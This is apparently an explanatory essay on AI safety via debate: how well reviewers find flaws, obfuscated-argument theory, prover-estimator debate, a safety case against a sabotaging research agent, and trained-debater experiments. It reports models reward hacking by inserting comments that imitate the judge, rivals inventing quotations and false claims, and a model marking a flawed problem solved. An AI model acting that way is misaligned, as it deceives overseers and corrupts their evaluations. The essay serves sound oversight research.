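Medical journals have tested how well expert readers find flaws by planting errors in papers and counting how many the readers report. In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues described inserting eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sending it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on two of the errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

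*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on a later, larger trial in which 607 BMJ reviewers each received the same three papers. Every paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a 2022 article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly three in ten. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a 2026 article on checking reports of medical trials.

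Training reviewers made little difference. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups then found more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

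The counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. In June 2015, Times Higher Education printed a letter from someone who had reviewed the paper with eight errors without knowing that it was part of an experiment. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper contained a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. This reviewer scored at most three out of eight in the experiment, though identifying one fatal flaw would be enough to win a debate.

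In the 2008 analysis, reviewers caught biased randomisation, a faulty method of deciding which patients receive which treatment, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who recommended acceptance or revision.

A reviewer has nine chances to find something wrong in a paper with nine major errors, but an obfuscated argument may have only one false step. If a reviewer catches a typical major error three times in ten, they would miss the error in a paper with only one about seven times in ten. This is a rough guide, because some errors are much easier to spot than others.

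A debate rival, unlike a reviewer, also knows that the conclusion is false and wins by showing why. A reviewer has no particular reason to think that a given paper is wrong, may be short of time and gains little by finding another mistake. Reviewers would probably have found more errors if they had known that a paper contained a fatal one and their success had depended on finding it, so the journal experiments can't measure how often a debate rival would fail. But they do show that experts routinely miss faults in papers short enough to read in full, even though nobody designed those faults to be untraceable. Reviewers miss unplanted faults as well. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

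### A false proof that lasted eleven years

In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Mathematicians generally accepted it for 11 years, until 1890, when Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails.

In his proof, Kempe removes one country from the map, colours the rest, and then tries to put the missing country back. If its neighbours already use all four colours, he frees one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries. When the missing country has five neighbours, he sometimes needs two swaps. Either swap is harmless on its own, so a reader who checked them separately would have found nothing wrong. But the first swap can change the chain on which the second depends, and then two neighbouring countries may end up with the same colour.

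Kempe believed his proof and hid nothing. His conclusion was also true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976 using a computer. Readers in the 1880s had no independent grounds for thinking that the proof must contain an error, whereas a debater opposing a false conclusion does. Once Heawood had found his map, anyone could follow the colouring and see it fail. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater has anything like Heawood's map to show the judge.

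A flaw can thus be hard to find even when nobody has hidden it. The OpenAI team's rules work best against an advocate who deliberately hides a flaw and knows where it is, because the rival usually knows too. The journal experiments and Kempe's proof are evidence that competent readers can overlook errors for a long time. Of the human evidence here, only the physics trees support the further claim that an advocate can produce such errors on demand.

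A rule that punished advocates for concealing what they know would not have caught Kempe, who did not know his proof was flawed. It would also miss an obfuscating advocate who conceals only that a false step exists somewhere, because the rival has already told the judge that.

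## Debate rules under which the rival need not find the flaw

The rules from the physics trials favoured a rival who could say where an argument went wrong. Theorists have since tried two approaches, either making every step visible so that the rival can find the flaw with ordinary effort, or letting the rival win without finding it.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took the first route in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates it with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives an AI system a plan: search the literature, drop any study with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what remains with a standard statistical model. Many of these steps need human judgement, because somebody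 has to decide whether each study has a clear flaw. The debate works like this:

1. The advocate carries out the plan and writes down every step, including its prediction of what a person would say wherever the plan calls for judgement.
2. The rival names one step that it thinks is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step alone and rules on it.

The advocate can't hide a flaw, because each step is written out and small enough for the rival to check. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the plan requires, even if the other side uses far more to deceive, and the judge gives at most one verdict.

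People don't always give the same verdict on the same question, so the theorem also has a version that allows for this. At each step, the advocate states the probability that a person would say yes. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number, which neither controls, and that number fixes the answer to the step for the rest of the argument. If the rival thinks a stated probability is too far off, it stops the debate, and the judge tests the probability by collecting many verdicts on that step.

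The number of verdicts doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. In Holland and colleagues' version, it depends on how far errors in individual verdicts can shift the final result. Even if the result shifts by no more than the largest such error, the judge has to detect a discrepancy of one part in 600, which by their formula takes about twenty million verdicts. The constants are probably looser than necessary, since they were chosen to make a proof work. Still, the debate may need more human judgements than anyone could collect.

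The bigger drawback is the length of the written argument. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 10,000 steps that it can follow, and a person would need 10,000 smaller steps to follow each one. The written argument then has 100 million steps. A recursive debate with two levels would need only 20,000, made up of the model's own 10,000 steps and the 10,000 that break down the one in dispute. In software, doubly-efficient debate would require the coder to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Recursion removes that requirement, but it lets the advocate fill the upper level with claims that neither side can check.

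*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to catch an advocate who claims to know something it does not. In the factoring example, the advocate claims to know that various ranges contain no factor. The rival could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the advocate whether a range that contains one of them has a factor of the product. If the copy says no, the rival can refute it by producing the prime.

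This works only if the rival can make a puzzle that has a known answer and looks just like the ones in the debate. Some puzzles can't be made that way. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only known way to get an output of a required form is to try one input after another, so somebody setting such a puzzle has to search as hard as anyone solving it. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that repeated answers of "I don't know" would count against the advocate only if the planted puzzles were as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to state this condition in a useful form.

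### Giving odds on the subclaims

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, the rival doesn't have to find the flaw. The rival, called the *estimator*, gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the advocate, called the *prover*, has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. The designers compare this to code review, where finding a bug by reading is difficult, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

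A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw at that probability gives yes or no, and the prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives odds for every combination of true and false subclaims.
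4. A random draw from those odds picks one combination, which implies that the original claim is true or false. The prover gains if this result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim. The next round is about that subclaim, and the estimate in dispute is the probability the estimator has just given it.
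6. In the last round, the judge's verdict on a leaf replaces the random draw.

In each round, the prover gains or loses the size of the difference multiplied by that round's stake, and the estimator's result is the opposite. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. If the factor is 4 and three rounds come before the judge's, the starting reward is 1/256, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the last round is worth up to 1.

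In the earlier example, a program has a thousand functions and one bug that neither side can locate. The prover says that the program is correct. The estimator says that exactly one function is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives each function a 99.9% chance of working. Every combination drawn from these odds contains one faulty function, so it is always consistent with the estimator's claim that the program is certainly wrong.

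The prover now has to pick a function and say whether 99.9% is too low or too high. If it says too low, it gains 0.001 of the stake 999 times in a thousand and loses 0.999 of the stake once, so on average it gains nothing. Saying too high does no better. If the prover splits the function into a thousand parts and hides the bug again, the estimator puts the chance of a bug in each part at about one in a million. Under the older rules, the rival would have had to name the faulty function and would have failed 999 times out of a thousand.

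To do this in general, the estimator needs odds that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. The proof constructs them step by step, starting with the same odds for every combination. If a test within the prover's abilities reveals a difference from the truth when averaged over many questions, the odds shift in the direction the test indicates, and the process repeats. It must stop after a limited number of adjustments, and the prover can then gain at most a small margin from the remaining errors.

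The finished strategy mostly calls the prover's own strategy, so it doesn't need much more computation than the prover uses. But making the adjustments requires knowing the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run" because those answers are available only with exponential computing power. They show that a good estimator exists but don't give a practical way to find one. Training might find one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

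### Why a true argument also has to be stable

The estimator can use the same odds against an honest prover. Suppose all thousand functions work, but the estimator again insists that exactly one is faulty. The prover can pick any function and truthfully say that a 99.9% chance of it working is too low. If the estimator concedes, the prover gains only 0.001 of the stake. If stakes grow fourfold each round, this gain recovers 1.6% of the starting reward that the prover lost because of the estimator's false opening claim.

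The rules therefore protect an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only slightly. The *stability constant* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors. If the constant is 4 and no subclaim's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability is off by at most four points.

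Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies do. As in the earlier example of the 99 papers, the majority holds unless at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. To call the claim false while spreading its doubt as thinly as possible, an estimator must give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. The prover can then pick any sound study and earn a reward for an error of that size. The stability constant is 4 because an error of a quarter in each study is just enough to change the conclusion completely.

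The same calculation for other majorities shows how quickly the protection weakens as the evidence becomes more balanced:

| Share of studies that favour the drug | Stability constant | Doubt needed about each favourable study to overturn the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 44% |
| 67% | 4 | 25% |
| 55% | 11 | 9% |
| 51% | 51 | 2% |

According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the main theorem in the earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, where the chance of one subclaim depends on the answers to others. The corrected definition considers each subclaim's probability on its own. In the program with no bugs, the estimator's odds are only 0.1% off for any single function. But given that 999 functions work, the same odds imply that the last one must be faulty, which is completely wrong. The corrected definition counts these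 odds as a small error, which a stable argument has to withstand. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake.

Many sound arguments fail this test. If a conclusion needs every one of its subclaims to be true, the stability constant equals the number of subclaims. A thousand-step proof split directly into its steps has a constant of 1,000. The stakes could grow a thousandfold each round to allow for this, but early rewards would then be so small that training would do no better than sending the rival to a random branch. Splitting the proof in half repeatedly doesn't help either, because the constant at each level is 2, the same as the number of subclaims.

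An argument can be unstable without being a proof. One example from discussions of the protocol is the question of whether the largest person alive is male. If men and women were almost the same size, a tiny difference between the two groups could settle the answer, so a judge would have to estimate that difference extremely accurately.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these losses because the protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one. They suggest that debaters could put mathematical subclaims into Lean, a language with computer-checkable proofs, and use debate for conclusions that rest on uncertain evidence. For software, the coder could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them doesn't defeat the case for the program. The prover needs only one stable way of breaking down the problem, and training should lead it to use that one.

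### What the theorem promises

*Completeness* means that a prover with a true answer can win. In prover-estimator debate, if the honest prover can answer every subclaim that might come up and its argument is stable, it gets at least the starting reward on average, regardless of the estimator's strategy or computing power. An estimator who lies about the main claim must either keep lying until the judge reaches a leaf or return to the truth earlier and contradict its previous estimate. The stakes grow so that the prover then gains more than it has lost.

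*Soundness* means that a prover doesn't gain by arguing for a false answer. For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator of limited extra size that holds the prover's average reward to roughly the starting reward times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right on 70% of questions therefore gets at most about 70% of the starting reward. Soundness doesn't require stability, so the designers say that an unstable argument makes the method less useful but not less safe.

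Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two results to predict that, if the conditions hold on nearly all questions, training will produce a prover that answers nearly all questions correctly. The prediction assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best reply, an outcome called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In training, this means updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

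The prediction requires a lot of precision. With a stability constant of 4 and three rounds before the judge's, limiting errors to 5% of questions means that the honest prover's argument can be unstable on at most one question in 25,600. The same limit applies to questions where the prover can't answer some subclaim. Training also has to bring the prover's payoff within about 0.00004 of the best it could achieve, on a scale from −1 to 1.

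The bound on the estimator's computation is also very large. It grows eightfold with each subclaim added to a split, so each split has to be small. Each additional level multiplies the bound by the square of the stability constant and the number of leaves by the number of subclaims in a split. If the constant is 4, the bound improves on checking every leaf in a deep tree only when each claim has more than 16 subclaims. With 17 subclaims, the eightfold growth alone contributes a factor of about two quadrillion. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less computation, but they don't show that the method would be practical.

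The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions, so the judge may reward the wrong debater on any particular question. This matters less in training, where errors can average out over many debates, than when a single decision depends on the result.

### Picking a subclaim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the odds with a simpler rule. The advocate splits its claim and gives an answer to each subclaim. If the rival shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the advocate loses immediately. Otherwise the rival picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues about that one. The rival needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not whether any of them is true.

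If the advocate's claim is false and the constant is 4, the weights give each pick at least a one-in-four chance of landing on a false subclaim. Suppose the tree has five levels and each claim rests on 99 papers or other pieces of evidence, so that it has about 9.5 billion leaves in full. One debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the advocate, so about 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance of doing so at least once.

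This rule works on every question that has a sufficiently stable argument. The honest debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what its opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator may need a different and complicated reply to each dishonest strategy. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable under this rule.

The proof assumes the judge is always correct, and an honest advocate is supposed to win every debate. If a judge made a mistake on one leaf in a thousand, and each mistake made the advocate lose a debate, an honest advocate would have less than a 1% chance of winning 4,700 debates in a row. Allowing some losses would help only if judges made mistakes much less often than the method exposed a false claim, and in this example the method could expose one as rarely as once in 1,024 debates.

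Both sides must also agree in advance on how the subclaims determine the conclusion, and a person must be able to confirm that each split is valid. In the drug example, someone would have to accept that a majority of published studies settles the question. Formal models of selective argument address a different problem, in which an advocate picks only favourable true steps on the way to a correct answer.

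### What the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered the judge's workload separately in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In a calculation with a million simple steps in a thousand layers, the debaters can start from the result and work back one layer at a time. This produces a record of about 1,000 bits, and the judge has to read nearly all of it. If the advocate writes out every step instead, the record is longer, but the judge reads only the 23 bits described earlier.

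They proved that this applies to every problem that the original form of debate can decide efficiently. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. It can't be much smaller, because a judge needs at least 20 bits to decide a million-bit question whose answer depends on every bit. Letting the judge make random choices doesn't improve on this growth.

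The result suggests that the judge's attention need not be the main obstacle to debate. But the measure doesn't count how much the debaters write, and the debaters in the model are still all-powerful, so the result doesn't help a rival who can't find the wrong step.

### Whether this solves the problem

When the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate came out, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought it was a bit misleading for the title to refer to avoiding obfuscation. The July 2026 version has the same title, but its abstract describes the method only as a way to "mitigate" the problem.

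Barnes said she had always regarded the problem as one of completeness. Judges can always protect themselves by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but then they reject honest ones too. She didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples, and the theorem seems to support her. It applies only when the honest side has a stable argument, but the honest trees from the physics trials were long and often required the judge to be at least 99% confident about a single node.

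She hoped the problem would rarely come up in practice, either because debaters can't construct obfuscated arguments for most claims or because there is usually a compact, stable argument for anything they know. She thought it plausible that her own method of constructing obfuscated arguments would fail in many cases. She also thought the honest debaters in her trials might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought exceptions were easy to find. For example, a model might learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without ever seeing a translation. It could be right about what a sentence means but have no short argument that would convince a person.

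The alternative is a protocol that determines whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw. In the factoring example, it would have to distinguish the proof about the primality test from the claims about ranges. If such a protocol worked in general, judges could trust some long, unstable arguments. Even then, Barnes noted, models might know things for which there is no argument that people can understand.

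Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes why she had doubts. She might already have known that the problem concerned only completeness, in which case he thought the result should still be significant news to most people who had worried about it. Or she might think the proof that a good estimator exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that her objection was the one about completeness.

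Pfau agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority. He proposed testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in that debate.

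Irving agreed with Barnes that the practical question was still open. He hoped for more trials with people and for question sets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought later experiments on supervising AI had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted the new trials to use well-trained judges and to keep the high standard of accuracy set in her own.

In 2025 the designers also argued that a claim with enough independent evidence always has a stable argument, because a majority of the evidence can be right even if some of it is wrong. This partial answer relied on the definition of stability they later corrected. It also requires people to know that the pieces of evidence are independent, which may be hard to judge even with only three pieces.

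Another reader asked whether the prover could hide a flaw that the estimator couldn't notice. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of a model would. Letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context would help if the two were similar. If the prover was much stronger or a very different model, he expected it to find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. So the guarantee doesn't cover a weak but trusted model checking a stronger one.

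Another objection was that a prover who chooses the subclaims could exploit judges' systematic errors, such as always underestimating how likely negative claims are. Irving answered that debate is a quicker way of evaluating a large tree of judgements, so if people's mistakes would make the answer from the full tree wrong, a faithful shortcut would be wrong too. Some rules might withstand particular kinds of error, but proving that the estimator can resist obfuscation doesn't address judges' systematic errors.

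### What a safety case would need

Developers may eventually have to make a *safety case* for an AI system, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. Obfuscated arguments could undermine such a case, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Pfau and Irving wrote with two colleagues in 2025, shows where in the argument this could happen. Its example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed datacentre. The agent might work for 12 hours on something that would take people one or two weeks, then return the equivalent of a research paper. The risk is that the agent might deliberately sabotage the research.

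The case has four main claims: training has taught the agent to debate well, debating well leads to mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low because training continues during use, and a few errors can't cause unacceptable harm. Obfuscated arguments threaten the claim about correct answers. The sketch describes a hypothetical exhaustive debate in which judges examine every argument and counterargument. The actual debate follows only one path and should give almost the same answers, but it won't if obfuscated arguments can win.

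The sketch needs a proof at this point, and its designers expected prover-estimator debate to provide one. The proof then published in 2025 had the mistake about stability, so a developer who relied on it at the time would have had a gap in the middle of the safety case. The argument also requires that small errors don't change the outcome of the exhaustive debate, but the sketch leaves the evidence for this blank. A question without a stable argument should get no answer, which is safe, but an agent that can answer few research questions isn't very useful. According to the sketch, it is plausible that research taste is especially hard to defend step by step.

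Prover-estimator debate also doesn't stop a debater from using a word in different senses in different subclaims, as happened with the iceberg. Cross-examination prevents this, and the sketch expresses hope that future rules will combine the two. The July 2026 rules take a small step in that direction by making the prover give its last-round evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate has taken.

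Even if obfuscation were completely solved, the safety case would still need evidence that the agent didn't avoid certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and that human judgements are accurate enough. According to the sketch, the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques", and a paper could pass a debate about whether it contains untrue claims and still mislead its readers with true ones.

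## Language models as debaters and fault-finders

The theorems can't establish how often a trained rival would know that a conclusion is false and still fail to find the faulty step. Experiments with language models could measure this, but hardly anyone has designed one to do so. Irving was referring to this gap when he called later experiments too underpowered to detect the problem.

Barnes blamed shallow debates on the usual aim of beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin, so she wanted new trials to keep the stricter standard she had used in her own. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, which leaves few resources for each one and makes them shallow. Depth matters because an opponent can check every line of a short argument.

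### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate. They used two copies of Llama 3.2, a small open model with one billion parameters. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages of several thousand words. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final subclaims.

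Hardly anything improved, with the estimator's accuracy hovering around 60% and the prover's average reward staying mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though it could see the passage, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

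Guan and Hou draw a stronger conclusion than their data support. They conclude that the models fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator or no longer conveying information, and that the cause is structural rather than a matter of scale. But they report that the trained prover behaved much like an untrained one, so it can't have learned to exploit much. They also trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, not to win the game in the theorem.

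The researchers acknowledge that they built no test with hidden flaws, did not measure obfuscation, and kept the debates too shallow for the deep trees in which the problem arises. A prover that can't split a reading question into relevant parts is also unlikely to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

### Rivals that win without finding a flaw

Other teams have used a simpler, non-recursive format in which an advocate writes a solution, a rival criticises it and a judge decides. Their main concern is *reward hacking*, where a model learns to earn high marks from the judge without doing the task well.

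Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics at Google DeepMind. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. In the baseline, the judge graded the model's solution directly. In the debate version, the model also played a rival that criticised the solution in at most 150 words, and the judge read this criticism before deciding. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

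In the baseline, the advocate's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. With a rival, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the advocate's accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a rival, 72.6% in the baseline, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain over the baseline is based on four debate runs and three baseline runs, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty. They consider the more stable accuracy the more important finding.

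The rival's behavior was less encouraging. It pointed out steps the advocate had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, and by the end it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed the advocate had misread the question.

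In a summary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the advocate's first answer after training, so the rival may lie as long as its pressure improves that answer. They concede that the word limit may also stop a rival from explaining a subtle flaw.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to testing whether a rival can find the flaw. They kept the advocate fixed and trained the rival with rewards based on the correct answers. The rival learned to sort solutions into right and wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Similarly, a rival facing an obfuscated argument may recognize that it is wrong but be unable to convince the judge. However, the team suspects that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway, and it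 did not study these transcripts in detail.

One of the rival's prompts covered the case where it could not find a flaw. The rival was instructed never to call a solution correct just because it had found no mistake, since "isolating the mistake is difficult", and to direct the judge to the part that most needed attention. But the team measured final answers, rewards and verdicts, none of which shows whether the rival named the faulty step. Obfuscated arguments were also unlikely on these problems, because a rival could often refute a wrong answer by working out the right one.

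A smaller experiment, which Pfau helped to supervise, came out in July 2026 with a worse result for the judge. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, debated problems from the harder levels of a standard mathematics test, and Llama 3.1 8B judged. The advocate's accuracy on unseen problems rose to a level between that of a model trained only on the judge's marks and that of a model trained on the correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps of training, mainly because it had started to reject correct solutions.

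The rival had learned to emphatically condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate. In the longer version, it first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the last turn, when the advocate could no longer reply. The team called these results, which come from a single random seed, "signs of life", and did not test for obfuscated arguments. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens, or perhaps 550 words. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debaters had also nearly mastered the problems before training began.

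### More rounds, better judges

Arcadia Alignment, a group doing empirical work on debate, used selection instead of training. For each question it generated up to 50 answers, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 replies to each criticism, and a judge scored the combinations. Choosing the best-scoring answer out of *N* imitates the pressure that training puts on a model to please the judge, and a larger *N* increases that pressure. One question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost around $500, so the main study has only 28 questions, covering programming, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated and Qwen3.6-35B judged, and additional runs used other models.

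Without a rival, more optimization pressure raised the judge's scores for the chosen answers to the programming and Lean questions but made those answers correct less often. Adding one criticism largely removed this overfitting. A reply from the advocate raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. Using the rival's most damaging criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference, though the group thinks its questions may be too easy to show a benefit.

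The debaters had no private reasoning, because it would have cost too much. A rival would often announce a flaw, find that it was not one, try another, and only then reach a real error, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it. Arcadia did not plant hidden flaws, but its method could in principle have favoured them, since a wrong answer with a flaw that rivals couldn't explain would score well and become more common as *N* rose. In some tests with a rival, accuracy began to curve downward at high pressure, but a weak judge would produce the same pattern.

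*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested single verdicts with no such pressure. A stronger model wrote an answer, a copy of that model chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model from the same family judged. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A rewritten version from June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics, with more than 700 problems per pairing. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. A judge who accepted every answer from the Opus advocate would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

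| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Advocate also defends it | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
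| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate over a one-sided defence. In mathematics, however, hearing the advocate defend its answer made all three judges do worse than seeing the answer alone, and the gpt-oss judge did no better with a debate than with just the answer. Part of debate's benefit therefore came from undoing the harm done by one-sided argument.

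Debate helped when the rival was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the rival said. In a sample of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts on programming, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a rival, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the rival was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often accepted what the rival said without checking it. Further exchanges after the rival's first statement made almost no difference, though they did in Arcadia's tests, where the advocate's answers had already been selected to please the judge. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that an extra round helped a weakened judge but not the standard one.

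Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the theory assumes a different debate structure and particular gaps in computing power. That explains why the theorems don't carry over, but under any protocol, a program can contain a bug that the rival can't find. Their experiment was poorly suited to finding such cases because when the rival erred, it had mostly accepted a wrong answer as right, whereas the rival in an obfuscated argument knows the answer is wrong. The advocate also wasn't assigned a false claim to defend. A reader of the June account objected that this was a scaffolded grader rather than adversarial debate, and the team agreed that it was not adversarial.

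### Errors that somebody has already found

Benchmarks for reviewing papers test fault-finding more directly, on longer texts. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers, averaging nearly 13,000 tokens, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors in a single reading, and only about one in sixteen of its reports matched a known error. It did better on faulty equations and proofs, finding 62.6% within four attempts, but found none of the duplicated figures.

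Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used language models to insert 713 errors into peer-reviewed papers, with each error invalidating a key claim. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages.

Scores were much higher by June 2026. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in one reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and merges the reports, found 26. In a paper on Banach spaces, the tool constructed a counterexample to a claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro had accepted in its single reading.

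The tool's report compares its 89.7% with o3's 21.1%, but o3's result covers every type of error in SPOT, including duplicated figures, and comes from a stricter grader, so the real improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Son and colleagues also chose recent papers so that the models of the time would not have seen them in training, but a 2026 model may have been trained on the retraction notices.

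Authors who tried the tool before submitting to two computer science conferences said it had found real problems, including "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". More than a third of the 733 who responded at one conference said it had found substantive gaps in their theory. But authors also complained that it sometimes declared correct arguments wrong, and only 56% and 65% of respondents at the two conferences found its comments mostly or entirely grounded in fact. In a debate, a judge who can't tell false alarms from real objections has to check each one.

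Finding the flaw may not be enough either. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on pairs of problems, one consistent and one with a planted flaw. In some of the failures, the model described the flaw and then marked the problem as solved.

High scores on these benchmarks are good evidence that models can find errors that people have found or planted. The scores don't measure how well an opponent would do against a flaw nobody can find, because no such flaw could be included in the benchmark. Like the BMJ's reviewers, though, the models had to look for errors without knowing which claim was false.

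*FaithSieve* (2026) uses two measures that fit the problem better. A system reads a mathematical proof and must accept it or give the number of the first faulty step. *Binary accuracy* measures how often it correctly tells valid proofs from invalid ones, while *exact accuracy* also requires the right step. A rival facing obfuscated arguments would have high binary accuracy and low exact accuracy, because it could tell that the arguments were flawed but not where.

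### What a proof checker settles

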